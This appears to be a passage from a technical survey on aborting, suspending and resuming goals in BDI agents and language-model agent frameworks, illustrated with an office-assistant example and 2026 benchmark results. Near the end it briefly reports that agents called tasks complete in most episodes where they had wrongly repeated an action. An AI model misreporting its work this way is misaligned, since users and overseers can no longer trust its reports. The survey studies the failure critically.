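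An agent should also consider aborting the other parallel branches of a plan when one branch fails and the plan needs all of them. Suppose Alice finds a fatal flaw in her results and tells the assistant that she cannot finish the paper. The tracking goal fails and clearance for the paper is now pointless, so the assistant aborts the clearance branch and withdraws the request. The plan also fails, because it cannot succeed without the paper, and its failure method runs.

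In the 2007 example, this failure method also cancels the paper number. The clearance plan's abort method withdraws the request, but its failure method is empty. This makes sense because the plan normally fails when the manager says no, which leaves no pending request to withdraw. Plans therefore need separate methods for failure and aborting, even if the two are sometimes identical.

The combined version by Harland and colleagues can abort parallel branches when the order comes from above, as in Alice's cancellation. It doesn't yet abort one branch because another has failed, since it is hard to tell when it should. Suppose the assistant tracks Alice's writing through a shared folder and the folder goes offline. If the assistant has another plan, such as asking her once a week, it would be a mistake to withdraw the clearance request. Under the 2007 rule, the agent avoids this mistake because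 it aborts the other branch only when the whole first branch has failed, after it has run out of alternatives.

The remaining situation is a change of priorities, for instance when Alice asks for a new laptop and the budget will not cover both the laptop and the conference. Either Alice or the agent's own reasoning about resources has to decide which goal to give up, and the procedure only carries out the decision. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that the cost of aborting should influence this decision, so that an agent is more strongly committed to goals that are more costly to abandon. The agent would have to recalculate this cost as the plan goes on. Giving up the conference takes one message to the registry in the first week, but costs perhaps several hundred dollars once the assistant has bought a ticket.

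### Actions, plans or goals

A designer could attach cleanup to individual actions, as in a saga, or to goals, as Unruh and colleagues did. Thangarajah and colleagues preferred plans to actions for three reasons. First, attaching a method to every action would cause more overhead. Second, a plan is meant to be a coherent unit and is what a BDI agent deliberates about. Third, existing platforms already attached their failure methods to plans.

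The last of these makes the method easier to add to a platform and easier for programmers to learn, but it doesn't show that abort methods should be attached to plans.

Overhead was a better reason to attach cleanup to plans rather than actions in 2007 than it is for agents built on language models. Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), the add-on by Perera and colleagues, logs every action, but writing a log entry takes far less time than calling a language model. Such agents also often have no plan library, and so no plans to attach the cleanup to.

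The strongest case for attaching abort methods to plans is that the right compensation for an action often depends on its purpose. An email that made a request needs a different compensation from one that gave an apology or a reminder. The programmer who wrote the clearance plan knows that its email was a request and that the manager should receive a withdrawal. An entry in a table of tools would have to cover every email that any agent might send. RAC assumes that a tool has no side effects if it cannot find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it is wrong for a tool that sends email.

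In one experiment, Perera and colleagues tested action-level cleanup by having an agent book flights for three people. The third booking always fails, and the agent should then cancel the first two. An ordinary agent failed in all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. With RAC, the agent succeeded in two out of three. When they repeated the test with a more capable model, GPT-5.4, the agent failed all three times even with RAC. Three attempts are too few to say much about success rates, but evidently a complete log and a simple reversal for each action do not guarantee a correct cleanup.

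An abort method covers only the plan it is attached to, whereas compensation goals also cover plans added later. If the company introduces a third way to get clearance, through the legal department, and the author of the new plan forgets to write an abort method, an agent that aborts the plan will leave the request pending with the lawyers.

Thangarajah and colleagues object that the component designed by Unruh and colleagues has to keep its own record of what the agent is doing, which a BDI agent already has in its intentions. The two approaches can overlap, however, because an abort method can adopt a goal. A programmer can then specify what the plan may have left behind and let the agent decide how to deal with it. The programmer may still forget to write the method.

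The kitchen robot of Has and colleagues plans its cleanup from the state of the kitchen instead of using prewritten methods. Its planner can move an object, put down what the robot is holding, close a container or turn off a device. The goal is the same for every task, and the designers define a safe state once for each kind of object. If the simulator doesn't provide a food's type, the system looks it up in DBpedia, an online database drawn from Wikipedia.

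This approach needs no record of the robot's progress, because the robot can see the half-cut onion. It would work much less well in Alice's office, because the assistant can't see a pending request in the manager's inbox and there is no general rule for which messages and reservations in a company are "safe". A goal that covers every object also doesn't distinguish between what the robot took out and what somebody else left on the counter on purpose.

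### What the abort method has to find out

The procedure aborts only active children. A subgoal that has succeeded is no longer active, so the abort method of the plan that achieved it never runs. The plan above it is therefore responsible for cleaning up any effects the subgoal left in the world. In a saga, by contrast, every completed step has its own compensation, and the system runs them all.

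The rule leaves completed subgoals alone because their results are often worth keeping, like Alice's abstract, which she may want to send to another conference. But this gives the programmer who writes the upper plan an extra responsibility, which the office example doesn't quite meet. The table shows what the assistant would do if Alice cancelled at different points, assuming the two abort methods always try to withdraw the request and cancel the number.

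| When Alice cancels | What is left over | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Before it has obtained a paper number | Nothing | Tries to cancel a number that does not exist |
| While it is tracking the abstract | The number | Cancels the number |
| After it has adopted the clearance plan, but before it has sent the request | The number | Tries to withdraw a request that it never sent, then cancels the number |
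| While it is waiting for the manager | The number and the request | Withdraws the request, then cancels the number |
| After the manager has approved, while Alice is still writing | The number and the approval | Cancels the number |

In the last row, the assistant leaves the manager's approval in place, although company policy in the example reserves clearance for papers in progress. The clearance plan's abort method doesn't run because the clearance goal has already succeeded, and the submission plan's method deals only with the number. To prevent this, the submission plan's author would have to add a step that gives up any clearance already granted, and would need to know that clearance can be either an approval or a registered form, depending on which plan the assistant used. Again, the step could be a goal, such as "the company holds no clearance for this paper", so that the assistant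 works out the details.

In the first and third rows, the assistant does too much. Thangarajah and colleagues assume that the programmer will write a method that accounts for where the plan stopped. But in their formal example, the submission plan calls for cancelling the number no matter how far the plan has got, so any check has to be inside the cancellation itself.

Such a check is easy to get wrong. Suppose "cancel the paper number" is a goal with a single plan, whose precondition is that a number exists. If Alice cancels before there is a number, no plan applies, so the goal fails and the abort method fails too, even though there was nothing to clean up. The programmer needs either a second plan that succeeds by doing nothing, or a test in the abort method that skips the goal when there is no number.

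The test is simple if the agent records its progress. In the prototype by Harland and colleagues, the assistant adds the belief "allocated" after it obtains the number and "requested" after it asks for clearance, and an abort method can check both.

These beliefs are reliable only if the agent learns the result of every action. Zhu and colleagues study what a language-model agent should do when it doesn't. Suppose the assistant asks the registry for a number and the connection times out. The registry may never have received the request, it may have allocated a number but the reply was lost, or it may still be processing the request. The assistant doesn't have the belief "allocated", so a simple test for that belief would skip the cancellation, and in two of these three cases the company would end up with a stray number.

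Asking the registry whether there is a number helps, but a "no" isn't conclusive, since the original request may still go through later. The assistant has to know how long the registry can take, wait that long and then ask again. In the system by Zhu and colleagues, the agent keeps a list of every situation consistent with its observations, and it may act only if the action would do no harm in any of them. It can also wait, gather more evidence or hand the matter to a human operator.

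The planner could certify that the task was complete in 28 of 37 simulated cases, but so could each of three simpler policies, so the sophisticated planning gained little here. In a separate comparison, two language models certifiably completed 30 of 58 tasks when they received the planner's advice, but only 9 when they received the evidence alone. Seeing the evidence was often not enough for the models to work out what to do next. The tasks were about finishing the work rather than abandoning it, but an agent needs the same facts for both.

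Timing also causes a problem at the end of the plan. Harland and colleagues represent the final submission as a single action, so it will finish even if Alice cancels while it is in progress. Because aborting takes precedence over the agent's normal steps, the assistant would then cancel the number of a paper that the conference has just received. A better abort method would check whether the paper had been submitted and, if so, withdraw it or at least ask Alice.

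### When the cleanup itself fails

Thangarajah and colleagues assume that abort methods never fail, are never aborted, and finish in a finite time. Without this assumption, an abort method might need an abort method of its own, which might need another, and so on indefinitely. They call the assumption pragmatic and acknowledge that in reality an abort method may fail.

This assumption is weaker than it sounds, because an abort method that uses subgoals fails only when the agent has run out of plans for one of them. A designer can make failure less likely by providing several ways to clean up, especially ways that don't depend on the same mail server.

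If the method fails anyway, the agent by default stops running it and does not deliberate further, though SPARK lets the programmer specify a different response. Suppose every attempt to withdraw the clearance request fails. The assistant gives up on withdrawing it, then cancels the paper number and drops the submission goal. The manager still has the request, and the assistant has no goal left that would make it try again. The procedure does not notify Alice, so she will assume that everything is in order.

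In the formal version from 2007, the agent is slightly more persistent because, as the rules are written, it runs a plan's failure method if the abort method fails. The submission plan's abort and failure methods have the same content, so the assistant would try a second time to cancel the number if the first attempt failed. The clearance plan's failure method is empty, so the assistant would not retry a failed withdrawal.

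RAC has the opposite weakness. If a compensation fails, RAC records the error and reports it to the user, but according to the published algorithm it also ends the rollback, so actions further back in the log are not compensated. If RAC failed to withdraw Alice's clearance request, she would be told, but the paper number would remain. It would be better to continue the rest of the cleanup and also report what had failed. Neither design does both, although this would require only a list of unfinished cleanup that is kept after the intention ends.

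An agent may also have to report that the result is unknown. Zhu and colleagues point out that a compensation, like any other action, can time out and leave the agent unsure whether it worked. If the assistant cannot tell whether the registry has cancelled the number, it cannot count the cleanup as done or safely call it a failure.

The assumption that nobody aborts an abort method also has a drawback. In the 2011 account, a goal accepts no further commands while its abort methods are running. If Alice's travel problem is solved a minute after she cancels, she cannot call off the abort. She has to let the assistant finish withdrawing the request and cancelling the number, and then give it the submission goal again from the beginning.

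This is tolerable if the cleanup takes seconds. But suppose the clearance plan's abort method has the assistant withdraw the request and then wait for the manager, who is on holiday for two weeks, to acknowledge the withdrawal. The abort method will still finish in a finite time, as the assumption requires, but until it does, the clearance plan remains active, the submission plan cannot start its own cleanup, and the paper number stays in the registry. Alice can do nothing to speed it up. An abort method should therefore send its messages and end. If the agent needs to wait for replies, it should do so under a new goal that it can abort in the usual way.

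## Suspending a goal and its plans

Once the assistant has aborted the submission goal, Alice can only start again from the beginning. If she thinks she may solve her travel problem within a week, she would do better to suspend the goal, so that the assistant keeps its place in the plan and the paper number it already has.

*Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) describes how an agent can suspend a goal and its plans. A programmer can give a plan an optional *suspend method*, which the agent runs when it suspends the plan. As with abort methods, the paper assumes that a suspend method never fails and is never itself suspended.

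### Two passes through the tree

The agent goes through the goal-plan tree twice. In the first pass, it marks the goal and every active goal and plan below it *inactive*, so they stop taking steps. In the second pass, it starts again from the top, runs the suspend methods to do any cleanup the pause requires, and marks each goal and plan *suspended* once its cleanup is done.

Without the first pass, the lower plans would keep running until the agent reached them. Suppose Alice puts the paper on hold just before the assistant sends the clearance request. The clearance plan could send the request while the assistant was still dealing with the submission plan, and the assistant would then have to withdraw it.

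Suspend methods run from the top down, whereas abort methods run from the bottom up. Aborting a goal means aborting everything in progress below it, so the agent has no decision to make about the lower plans. When the agent suspends a plan, that plan's suspend method may abort the subgoals or let one of them finish. If the lower plans ran their methods first, the clearance plan might withdraw its request before the submission plan's method allowed clearance to go ahead.

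With the top-down order, a plan can give up something that its subgoals still depend on, such as the paper number in the clearance request. The first pass doesn't prevent this, because it stops the assistant but not the manager, who still has the request. A suspend method that gives up something shared should therefore first abort the subgoals that use it.

The order also depends on when the agent marks a plan as suspended, because the goals below it start their own cleanup only after that mark is set. In the 2008 version, the agent sets the mark after the plan's suspend method has finished. In their later combined version, Harland and colleagues set it before the method runs. The 2008 order is safer because, as the rules are written, the later order could let a lower plan start its cleanup before the method above has determined whether to suspend it.

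### Goals, plans and steps in progress

To suspend a goal, the agent does the following:

1. Mark the goal as suspended.
2. Attach a reconsideration condition, which specifies when to consider the goal again.
3. If it has already chosen a plan for the goal, suspend that plan.

To suspend a plan, it does the following:

1. Run the plan's suspend method, if there is one.
2. If the plan is still inactive, mark it as suspended. (It may not be, because the method may have aborted it or let it continue.)
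3. Suspend every step in progress that is still inactive.

If the step is a subgoal, the agent suspends it like any other goal. If the step is a wait, the agent removes it. In the formal version, the agent still records the awaited information if it arrives, but the plan doesn't advance. This could mislead Alice's assistant. If the manager sends approval before receiving the withdrawal of the request, the assistant will record a positive response, and it may rely on that response when Alice returns to the paper.

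An action in progress runs to its end, which can cause trouble if actions take time, because the procedure calls the suspend method before it deals with the steps in progress. If the assistant is still sending the clearance request, the method could try to withdraw it before the manager has received it. The formal version avoids this by treating each action as a single step. According to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), most BDI languages either halt the whole agent until an action is complete or leave the programmer to track its progress. In a language that halts the agent, the withdrawal cannot overtake the request, but the agent cannot begin to suspend anything until the action ends. In the others, the suspend method has to check whether the action has finished.

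If the agent has chosen a plan but not yet started it, Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that it drop the plan, since there is no progress to preserve. The agent must not treat the plan as failed, or it would look for another plan for the goal it is trying to suspend. After the pause, it chooses a plan again and may pick a different one, which seems an advantage if circumstances have changed. Thangarajah and colleagues left this shortcut out of their formal rules because it would have required a significant change to CAN.

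### What a suspend method can do

The 2008 paper uses the example of an assistant booking Alice's conference travel. It has obtained authorisation for the trip and is preparing her registration while it waits for quotes from the travel office. It then has to suspend the whole goal.

The plan for getting quotes has a suspend method that tells the travel office that the trip is on hold. The registration plan needs no such message. If the plan is simple enough to redo, its designer can have the suspend method abort it. If it is short and uses no resources, the method can let it finish. Otherwise the assistant pauses it in the default way.

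A plan's suspend method can also let one of the plan's subgoals finish while the plan itself is suspended. Suppose the assistant is entering Alice's details on the conference website. This requires an active web session, which may well expire during a long pause, so it makes sense to finish the form now. The suspend method adds a belief that exempts this subgoal from the plan's suspension. The plan's resume method should delete the belief, or the next suspension might not stop the subgoal.

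Exemptions like this need care, because a plan that keeps running after Alice tells the assistant to suspend it may do something she wanted to prevent. She is unlikely to mind if the assistant finishes the form, but she may well object if it then pays the registration fee.

Many plans will need a suspend method to release resources, since by default a suspended plan keeps whatever it holds. Suppose Alice has 2,000 dollars, the assistant has set aside 1,200 of them for a laptop, and the conference trip will cost at least 1,000. The assistant suspends the laptop purchase to free money for the trip. If the laptop plan has no suspend method, the 1,200 dollars remain set aside, so the assistant still cannot book the trip and neither goal can progress.

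### Alice puts the paper on hold

In an example from Harland and colleagues, Alice puts her paper on hold while the assistant is waiting for clearance and tracking her writing. In the first pass, the assistant marks the submission goal and its plan inactive, then does the same for the clearance and tracking goals and their plans. The table compares the second pass with what the assistant would do if Alice aborted the goal at the same point.

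| | Aborting | Suspending |
|---|---|---|
| First | Clearance plan: withdraw the request | Submission plan: no suspend method |
| Next | Tracking plan: no abort method | Clearance plan: withdraw the request |
| Last | Submission plan: cancel the paper number | Tracking plan: no suspend method |
| What the assistant keeps | Nothing | The goals, its place in each plan, and the paper number |

The clearance plan needs the same cleanup in both cases because company policy reserves clearance for active work. Without that policy, the assistant could have left the request with the manager, and the answer might have been ready by the time Alice returned to the paper. So whether a pause requires cleanup can depend on an organisation's rules, which whoever writes the plan has to know.

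As with aborting, the methods in the example don't deal with an approval that the manager has already given, so the paper would keep its clearance while nobody was working on it.

The published run of the prototype also differs from the procedure. In that run, the assistant suspends the lower goals first and uses the plans' abort methods, so it withdraws the request and then cancels the paper number. It still believes it has a number, and after Alice resumes the goal, it submits the paper without applying for a new one. The run is therefore poor evidence that the prototype suspends goals as Harland and colleagues describe.

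### Reasons to suspend

Thangarajah and colleagues list situations in which an agent might reasonably suspend a goal or plan. The most common is probably a conflict between goals. Two goals may need the same resource. By default, the agent then suspends the lower-priority goal until the other has finished the steps that cause the conflict. One goal may also interfere with conditions another needs. For example, if company policy forbids Alice from requesting a travel authorisation while another is pending, the assistant has to hold back the second request until the first is settled.

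An agent may also suspend a goal to save work. The laptop purchase and the conference trip both end with an invoice to the division office. If the laptop purchase reaches that step first, the assistant can suspend it until the trip reaches the same step, then submit one invoice for both. This makes the laptop purchase depend on the trip. If Alice cancels the trip, the assistant has to notice that the trip will never reach the invoice step, or the laptop purchase will stay suspended indefinitely.

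A goal can be blocked for reasons unrelated to the agent's other goals. For example, the government may advise against travel to the host country, so the trip makes no sense until the advice changes. The agent may also have no applicable plan, perhaps because the only human resources officer who can authorise travel is on holiday. In that case, the assistant can suspend the goal instead of letting it fail.

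The same researchers later changed their minds about goals without a plan. In *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (2013), Harland, Morley and colleagues have the agent drop such a goal. They argue that suspending it assumes a later search for a plan would turn out differently, and that the agent might accumulate many suspended goals. Dropping seems a sensible default when the agent has no idea whether a plan will ever become available, but suspending is clearly better when it knows that the officer will be back on Monday.

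Finally, the goal's importance may change, or somebody may ask the agent to stop. Alice might postpone buying a laptop because she hears a new model is coming out. Alice has complete authority over her assistant, but if the request comes from another agent, the assistant has to consider whether that agent has the authority to make it.

### Suspending or aborting

Most of these situations could also lead an agent to abort the goal. For instance, when the budget won't cover both the laptop and the trip, it makes sense to suspend the laptop purchase if Alice expects more money soon, and to abort it if she doesn't.

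Suspending is most useful when the agent has made progress that it would otherwise lose. In the 2011 paper by Thangarajah and colleagues, the rescue robot Alpha searches an area in ten parts. In the second part, it finds a survivor with a broken leg, so it suspends the search, helps carry the survivor to the base, and returns to the second part. Further calls for help interrupt it in the fifth and eighth parts, and each time it resumes where it left off. If it had aborted the search, it would have had to restart from the first part, unless it kept a separate record of where it had been.

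The 2008 paper lists factors that should affect how strongly an agent is committed to a goal, and so whether the agent should suspend or abort it. They include the goal's priority and deadline, the resources it still needs, its chance of success, the effort the agent has already put in, and how many of the agent's other goals and how many other agents depend on it. If the assistant gives up booking Alice's flight, it pays a cancellation fee and the whole conference trip fails.

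Past effort is a reason to keep a goal if it means that little work remains, or if its results would be hard to replace. But hours spent comparing laptops are no reason to keep the goal of buying one if Alice no longer needs it.

While a goal is suspended, the agent has to keep monitoring the reconsideration condition. When the condition becomes true, the agent has to deliberate about the goal again, and it may just suspend it once more. Suspension may be a greater burden on other people. A travel office that hears a trip is on hold doesn't know whether to keep working on the quotes, but if the trip were cancelled, it would know to stop.

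A suspended goal can also pass its deadline. In the 2013 paper, a Mars rover may suspend an experiment when its cameras detect an unusually coloured rock that might be worth investigating. One of the rover's goals is to explore a rock called Soufflé by dusk, and the goal fails if the rover has not done so by then. If dusk passes while this goal is suspended, the rover drops it.

This could be a problem for Alice, because dropping a goal involves no cleanup. If the submission deadline passes while the goal is suspended, the assistant drops the goal without cancelling the number. In the combined version by Harland and colleagues, the assistant doesn't check the deadline until the goal resumes, so the number also stays in the registry. A designer could avoid this by choosing a reconsideration condition that becomes true shortly before the deadline, when the assistant can still ask Alice whether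 to continue with the paper or abort it.

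## Resuming a suspended goal

A suspended goal stays on hold at least until its reconsideration condition becomes true. If the assistant suspends the laptop purchase for lack of money, the condition could be that Alice's budget has increased. If the agent suspends a plan but not the goal above it, the condition is attached to the plan. Thangarajah and colleagues also let the agent record other information, such as how long it expects the pause to last.

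Once the condition is true, the agent considers the goal the next time it deliberates. It may resume the goal, keep it suspended, abort it or choose another plan for it. By default it resumes the goal, but a programmer can replace the default with a procedure that weighs the alternatives.

The agent has to decide whether to resume the goal because the condition covers only the reason for the pause, and other things may have changed. By the time the budget increases, Alice may no longer need a laptop, or a more important goal may need the same money. In a similar example from Harland and colleagues, Alice returns to her paper but there is no money left for the trip, so the assistant may do better to abort the goal. Several suspended goals may also be waiting for the same event. If Alice wants both a laptop and a monitor, one budget increase makes both conditions true but may pay for only one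 item.

If the agent keeps the goal suspended, it may need a new condition. The old condition, that the budget has increased, would still hold, so the agent would deliberate about the laptop in every cycle. A more exact condition, such as 1,200 dollars being available, avoids most of this deliberation.

### The default procedure

A programmer can give a plan a *resume method*, which the agent runs when it resumes the plan, for instance to get back resources it released before the pause.

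To resume a goal, the agent does the following:

1. Remove the goal's suspended mark.
2. If it had already chosen a plan for the goal, resume that plan.
3. If it had not, choose one in the usual way.

To resume a plan, it does the following:

1. Mark the plan as active.
2. If the plan has a resume method, run it.
3. If the plan has no resume method, check its in-conditions. If one of them is false, abort the plan and try another plan for the goal.
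4. If the plan has not been aborted, continue with its next steps and resume its suspended subgoals.

The agent resumes the goal-plan tree from the top down, and it finishes a plan's resume method before it resumes anything below that plan. The lower plans can therefore use whatever the method has restored.

The default procedure doesn't check preconditions, because they matter only when the agent chooses a plan, and it made that choice before the pause. Suppose the assistant decided to book through the travel office because the trip was more than a month away. After the pause, only two weeks remain. The precondition is now false, but the office may still be able to make the booking, so abandoning the plan automatically would be wasteful.

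However, if the office refuses late bookings, the assistant will continue with a plan that cannot work. Thangarajah and colleagues leave such cases to the resume method, which can check the preconditions and re-establish them if necessary. In the closing discussion of their 2008 paper, they are stricter and recommend checking both kinds of condition. If one is false, the agent should either abort the goal or keep it suspended while trying to make the condition true again. A designer can avoid most of the difficulty by writing anything the plan needs throughout as an in-condition.

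A resume method may also be unable to recover a resource. Harland and colleagues assume that resume methods succeed, but they add that if one fails, the agent drops the goal by default. That would leave Alice's paper number in the registry. They prefer a method that detects the problem and signals the agent's higher-level reasoning to abort the goal, so that the abort methods run.

### Sending the clearance request again

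Suppose Alice returns to her paper and tells the assistant to resume the submission goal. The submission plan has no resume method, so the assistant checks the plan's in-condition, which still holds, and moves on to the two suspended subgoals, clearance and tracking.

The assistant withdrew the clearance request when it suspended the clearance plan. If it continued from where it had stopped, it would wait for an answer to a request that the manager no longer had. The plan's resume method therefore sends a new request before the assistant starts waiting again. Meanwhile, the assistant resumes tracking Alice's writing, a task that needs no preparation.

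The resume method should also delete any answer to the old request that the assistant recorded during the pause. Otherwise, the assistant would take it as the answer to the new request.

Alice might also have been promoted during the pause, so that she no longer needs her manager's clearance. The clearance plan's in-condition is then false, but the agent doesn't check in-conditions before it runs a resume method. Harland and colleagues expect the method to do so itself. If it doesn't, the agent discovers the problem only when the plan continues, after the new request has been sent. The agent then aborts the plan and withdraws the new request, so the manager receives two pointless messages. A resume method that affects other people should therefore begin by checking the in-condition.

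If Alice decides to give up the paper while it is on hold, the assistant should abort the suspended goal directly. Resuming it first would send the manager a request and then withdraw it. The clearance plan's abort method still runs, so it must be harmless when there is no request left to withdraw.

### The expired web session

In Thangarajah and colleagues' conference-booking example, the assistant's registration plan opens a session on the conference website, enters Alice's details and then submits an invoice. Entering the details is a subgoal with its own plan, whose in-condition is an active web session. The assistant suspends the whole booking while filling in the form, and the session expires during the pause.

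Under the default procedure, the assistant finds that the in-condition is false because the website has logged it out, so it aborts the plan for entering the details and looks for another. There is none, so the subgoal fails. The failure then passes up the tree, and the assistant gives up booking the trip unless it has an alternative at a higher level.

A resume method avoids this. Thangarajah and colleagues first suggest one that restarts the plan for entering the details. In their formal example, they instead give the registration plan above it a resume method that reopens the session. The agent works from the top down, so the session is open again before it reaches the lower plan.

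Reopening the session is enough only if the website has saved the half-completed form. If the new session starts with a blank form, the assistant would carry on from the fifth field and submit a registration without Alice's name. The in-condition would still hold because there is an active session, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. Restarting the lower plan is safer, and filling in the form twice does no harm before anyone submits it.

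Harland and colleagues also write that the agent aborts a plan whenever its in-condition becomes false, even while the plan is suspended. Taken literally, this rule would prevent both methods from working, because the assistant would abort the plan when the session expired, before any resume method could run. The repair works only if the agent ignores the in-conditions of suspended plans until it resumes them.

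### Other rules for resuming

Other BDI systems and planning agents use different rules for resuming goals. In JAM (Huber, 1999), the agent suspends a goal when a more important one comes up. According to Thangarajah and colleagues, the agent rechecks the suspended goal's context once the more important goal is complete. If the context still holds, the agent continues from where it stopped. Otherwise, it treats the goal as failed and drops it.

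In Jadex, a BDI platform written in Java, an adopted goal is an *option*, *active* or *suspended*. When a goal's context becomes invalid, the agent suspends the goal and ends all its plans and subgoals. When the context is valid again, the goal becomes an option, and the agent can choose when to activate it. The goal then starts from the beginning, because its earlier plans ended when it was suspended.

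*Dynagent* (Hayashi, Tokura and colleagues, 2009) presents an interruptible agent that makes its own plans by breaking tasks into smaller ones. According to Thangarajah and colleagues, earlier work on this agent describes how to track the conditions of a whole hierarchy of suspended goals and find the actions that would make them feasible again.

To compare these rules, suppose the assistant has obtained authorisation for Alice's trip, asked for quotes and filled in half the registration form. The government then advises against travel to the host country, so the assistant suspends the booking for two weeks, during which the web session expires. In JAM, an urgent goal would have to occupy those two weeks. The table shows what would happen afterwards if the plans had no resume methods.

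| Rule | The government has withdrawn its advice | The advice is still in force |
|---|---|---|
| Thangarajah and colleagues | Aborts the plan for the form and finds no other | Keeps the goal suspended |
| JAM | Continues with the form, and the next step fails | Drops the goal |
| Jadex | Starts the booking again with a new plan | Keeps the goal suspended |
| Hayashi and colleagues | Plans to log in again, then continues with the form | Finds no action that would help |

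JAM's check does not detect the expired session because the context concerns the trip as a whole. In-conditions on individual plans detect such problems earlier, but the default response when an in-condition is false is drastic.

Jadex's rule handles the expired session without special provision, since a new plan opens a new session. But the assistant would also ask for authorisation and quotes again, unless the plan first checked for existing ones. Starting afresh suits goals whose early steps take little effort to repeat and affect nobody else. A rescue robot that started afresh after searching half its area would lose a lot of work.

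Planning to restore the conditions is the most flexible rule and would have saved the registration without a resume method. But it requires a description of what each action changes, which a BDI plan library doesn't normally contain. It also helps only with conditions the agent can influence, so the assistant could use it to log in to a website but not to change the government's travel advice.

### Resuming from a checkpoint

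Agents built on language models usually resume from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's own state. For example, in LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, a developer builds the agent as a graph of *nodes*, which are pieces of code that might call a model or a tool. A node can pause the run with a command called an interrupt, for instance to ask a person for approval.

According to LangChain's documentation page *Interrupts*, LangGraph then saves the graph's state under an identifier and waits indefinitely. To resume the run, the developer's program calls the graph with the same identifier and the person's answer. If the program uses a different identifier, LangGraph starts a new run with an empty state.

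LangGraph restores the saved data and restarts the paused node from the beginning, so any code before the interrupt runs again. If the interrupt occurred inside a second graph that the node had called, LangGraph restarts both the calling node and the interrupted node inside the second graph.

Suppose a developer writes Alice's clearance plan as a single node, which emails the manager and then pauses for the answer. When the manager approves, LangGraph restarts the node, which sends the manager the same request again. The BDI assistant also sends a second request after a pause, but it does so because it withdrew the first.

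LangChain recommends several ways to avoid such repeats. One is to put the action after the interrupt, which would not work here because the email has to go out before the wait. The developer can instead move the email to an earlier node, which LangGraph doesn't restart after the interrupt. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes another option, which is to wrap the email in a *task*. LangGraph stores the result of a completed task and returns it on resumption instead of running the task again.

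However, a task that started but didn't finish does run again, so LangChain advises developers to check for existing results or use an idempotency key, a label that the program sends with a request. A service that receives two requests with the same key carries out only one.

A resume method that repeats an action on purpose needs a new key. If the assistant withdraws its clearance request and later sends a new one with the old key, the company's system may treat it as a duplicate and ignore it. A retry after a crash should keep the old key.

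LangGraph has no direct equivalent of a resume method. In the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer named Anthony asked whether a node could detect that LangGraph was resuming it. Another user replied that there was no supported way, and that developers should assume everything before the interrupt will run again. They can split the node in two, or record in the saved state that a step is done.

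The developer also has to provide the decision that BDI researchers build into resumption. LangGraph resumes when the surrounding program calls it, and it restores the state saved at the pause. If Alice has been promoted in the meantime, the agent will keep seeking her manager's clearance unless the developer has added a node that checks whether she still needs it.

### Tests of resumption

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five agent frameworks resume, mostly using small programs without a language model. Khan kept a separate record of every action with an outside effect to check whether any happened twice.

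LangGraph did not repeat completed work after an interrupt. After a crash, however, it reran a completed task whose result it had already saved. Its developers present saved results as protection against repeated work in both cases, so anyone who relies on those results to prevent duplicate payments should add idempotency keys.

According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring from a checkpoint will not re-run completed work. Khan tested this by letting one step finish, making the next one crash and then restoring the run. CrewAI ran the finished step again. The saved state ended with the correct total because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the initial values, so only Khan's separate record showed that the action had happened twice. If the step had charged Alice's card, she would have paid twice, and the assistant's own data would still have looked right.

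A third framework, pydantic-graph, could not resume after a crash in the middle of a node, which is the only reason it repeated nothing.

Waiting for a person worked better. In all three frameworks that can pause a run until someone answers, the pending question survived a crash, and the action happened once after the reply. However, LangGraph could repeat the action when more than one answer arrived. Khan had between 2 and 16 processes resume the same paused run almost simultaneously, and over 400 trials the approved action happened 2,628 times instead of 400. This could happen in practice if, for example, two servers both process the manager's click on "approve".

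LangGraph also kept using the original answer when Khan resumed a second time from the same checkpoint with a different one. This happened in all 80 runs with two Claude models. A better model would not have helped, because the fault is in how the framework looks up the answer.

Many deployed agents cannot resume after a restart. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examined 265 agent systems that need to keep their state and found that 99 lose a conversation, a paused run or a memory when they restart. Most of the 99 had no permanent storage. About two in five of the systems that pause for human input lose the paused run, and 88.5 percent of the systems that work in the background have no mechanism for resuming an interrupted run. For these systems, a restart amounts to dropping the goal without cleanup, possibly without anyone noticing.

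Built-in resume functions can also be unreliable. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test in which agents carry out AI research for 12 to 24 hours, reports that runs had to be restarted after network failures and crashes. The resume function of Anthropic's Claude Code did not work reliably at the time. OpenAI's Codex sometimes started a new conversation without reporting an error, so the agent continued without its earlier findings.

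When an agent resumes without knowing whether its last action took effect, the model may have to decide whether to repeat it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied this decision in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. When the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked first and repeated the action in only 0.5 percent of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, checking found no sign of it, and the same models repeated the action in 56 percent of episodes. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent.

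Li's results support putting the protection in the service as well as in the agent. The agents described the task as complete in 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, so a user also cannot rely on the agent's own report.

*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests whether voice agents resume what they were saying after an interruption. The user interrupted five agents while they were reporting results, and their instructions told them to continue afterwards. On average, they did so in 74 percent of cases after a simple pause, but in only 49 percent after the user had asked a question. Even agents that usually resumed could leave information out. Google's Gemini resumed in 90 percent of cases after a pause, but its rate of omitted information was 43 percent. Unlike a BDI agent, which explicitly stores its place in the plan, these agents had to work out from the conversation what they had already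 told the user.

None of these tests covers whether the agent should still continue. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a test in which the user adds to, corrects or withdraws part of a request while an agent is working on a website. When the user added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55 percent of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the others completed between 23 and 44 percent. The tasks are hard, so some of these failures would probably have occurred without an interruption, and newer models may well do better. The user also told the agents what had changed, whereas an agent that resumes after two weeks often has to find this out for itself.

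## A formal semantics for aborting, suspending and resuming together

If Alice puts her paper on hold and then gives it up, the assistant has to abort a goal it has already suspended. This is difficult because the abort methods have to run while every step of the plans is on hold. Thangarajah and colleagues avoided the problem in 2008 by leaving aborting out of their formal rules for suspension, to keep the rules manageable. They also assumed that an agent would never suspend something it was in the middle of aborting. Harland and colleagues later wrote a single set of rules for failing, aborting, suspending and resuming.

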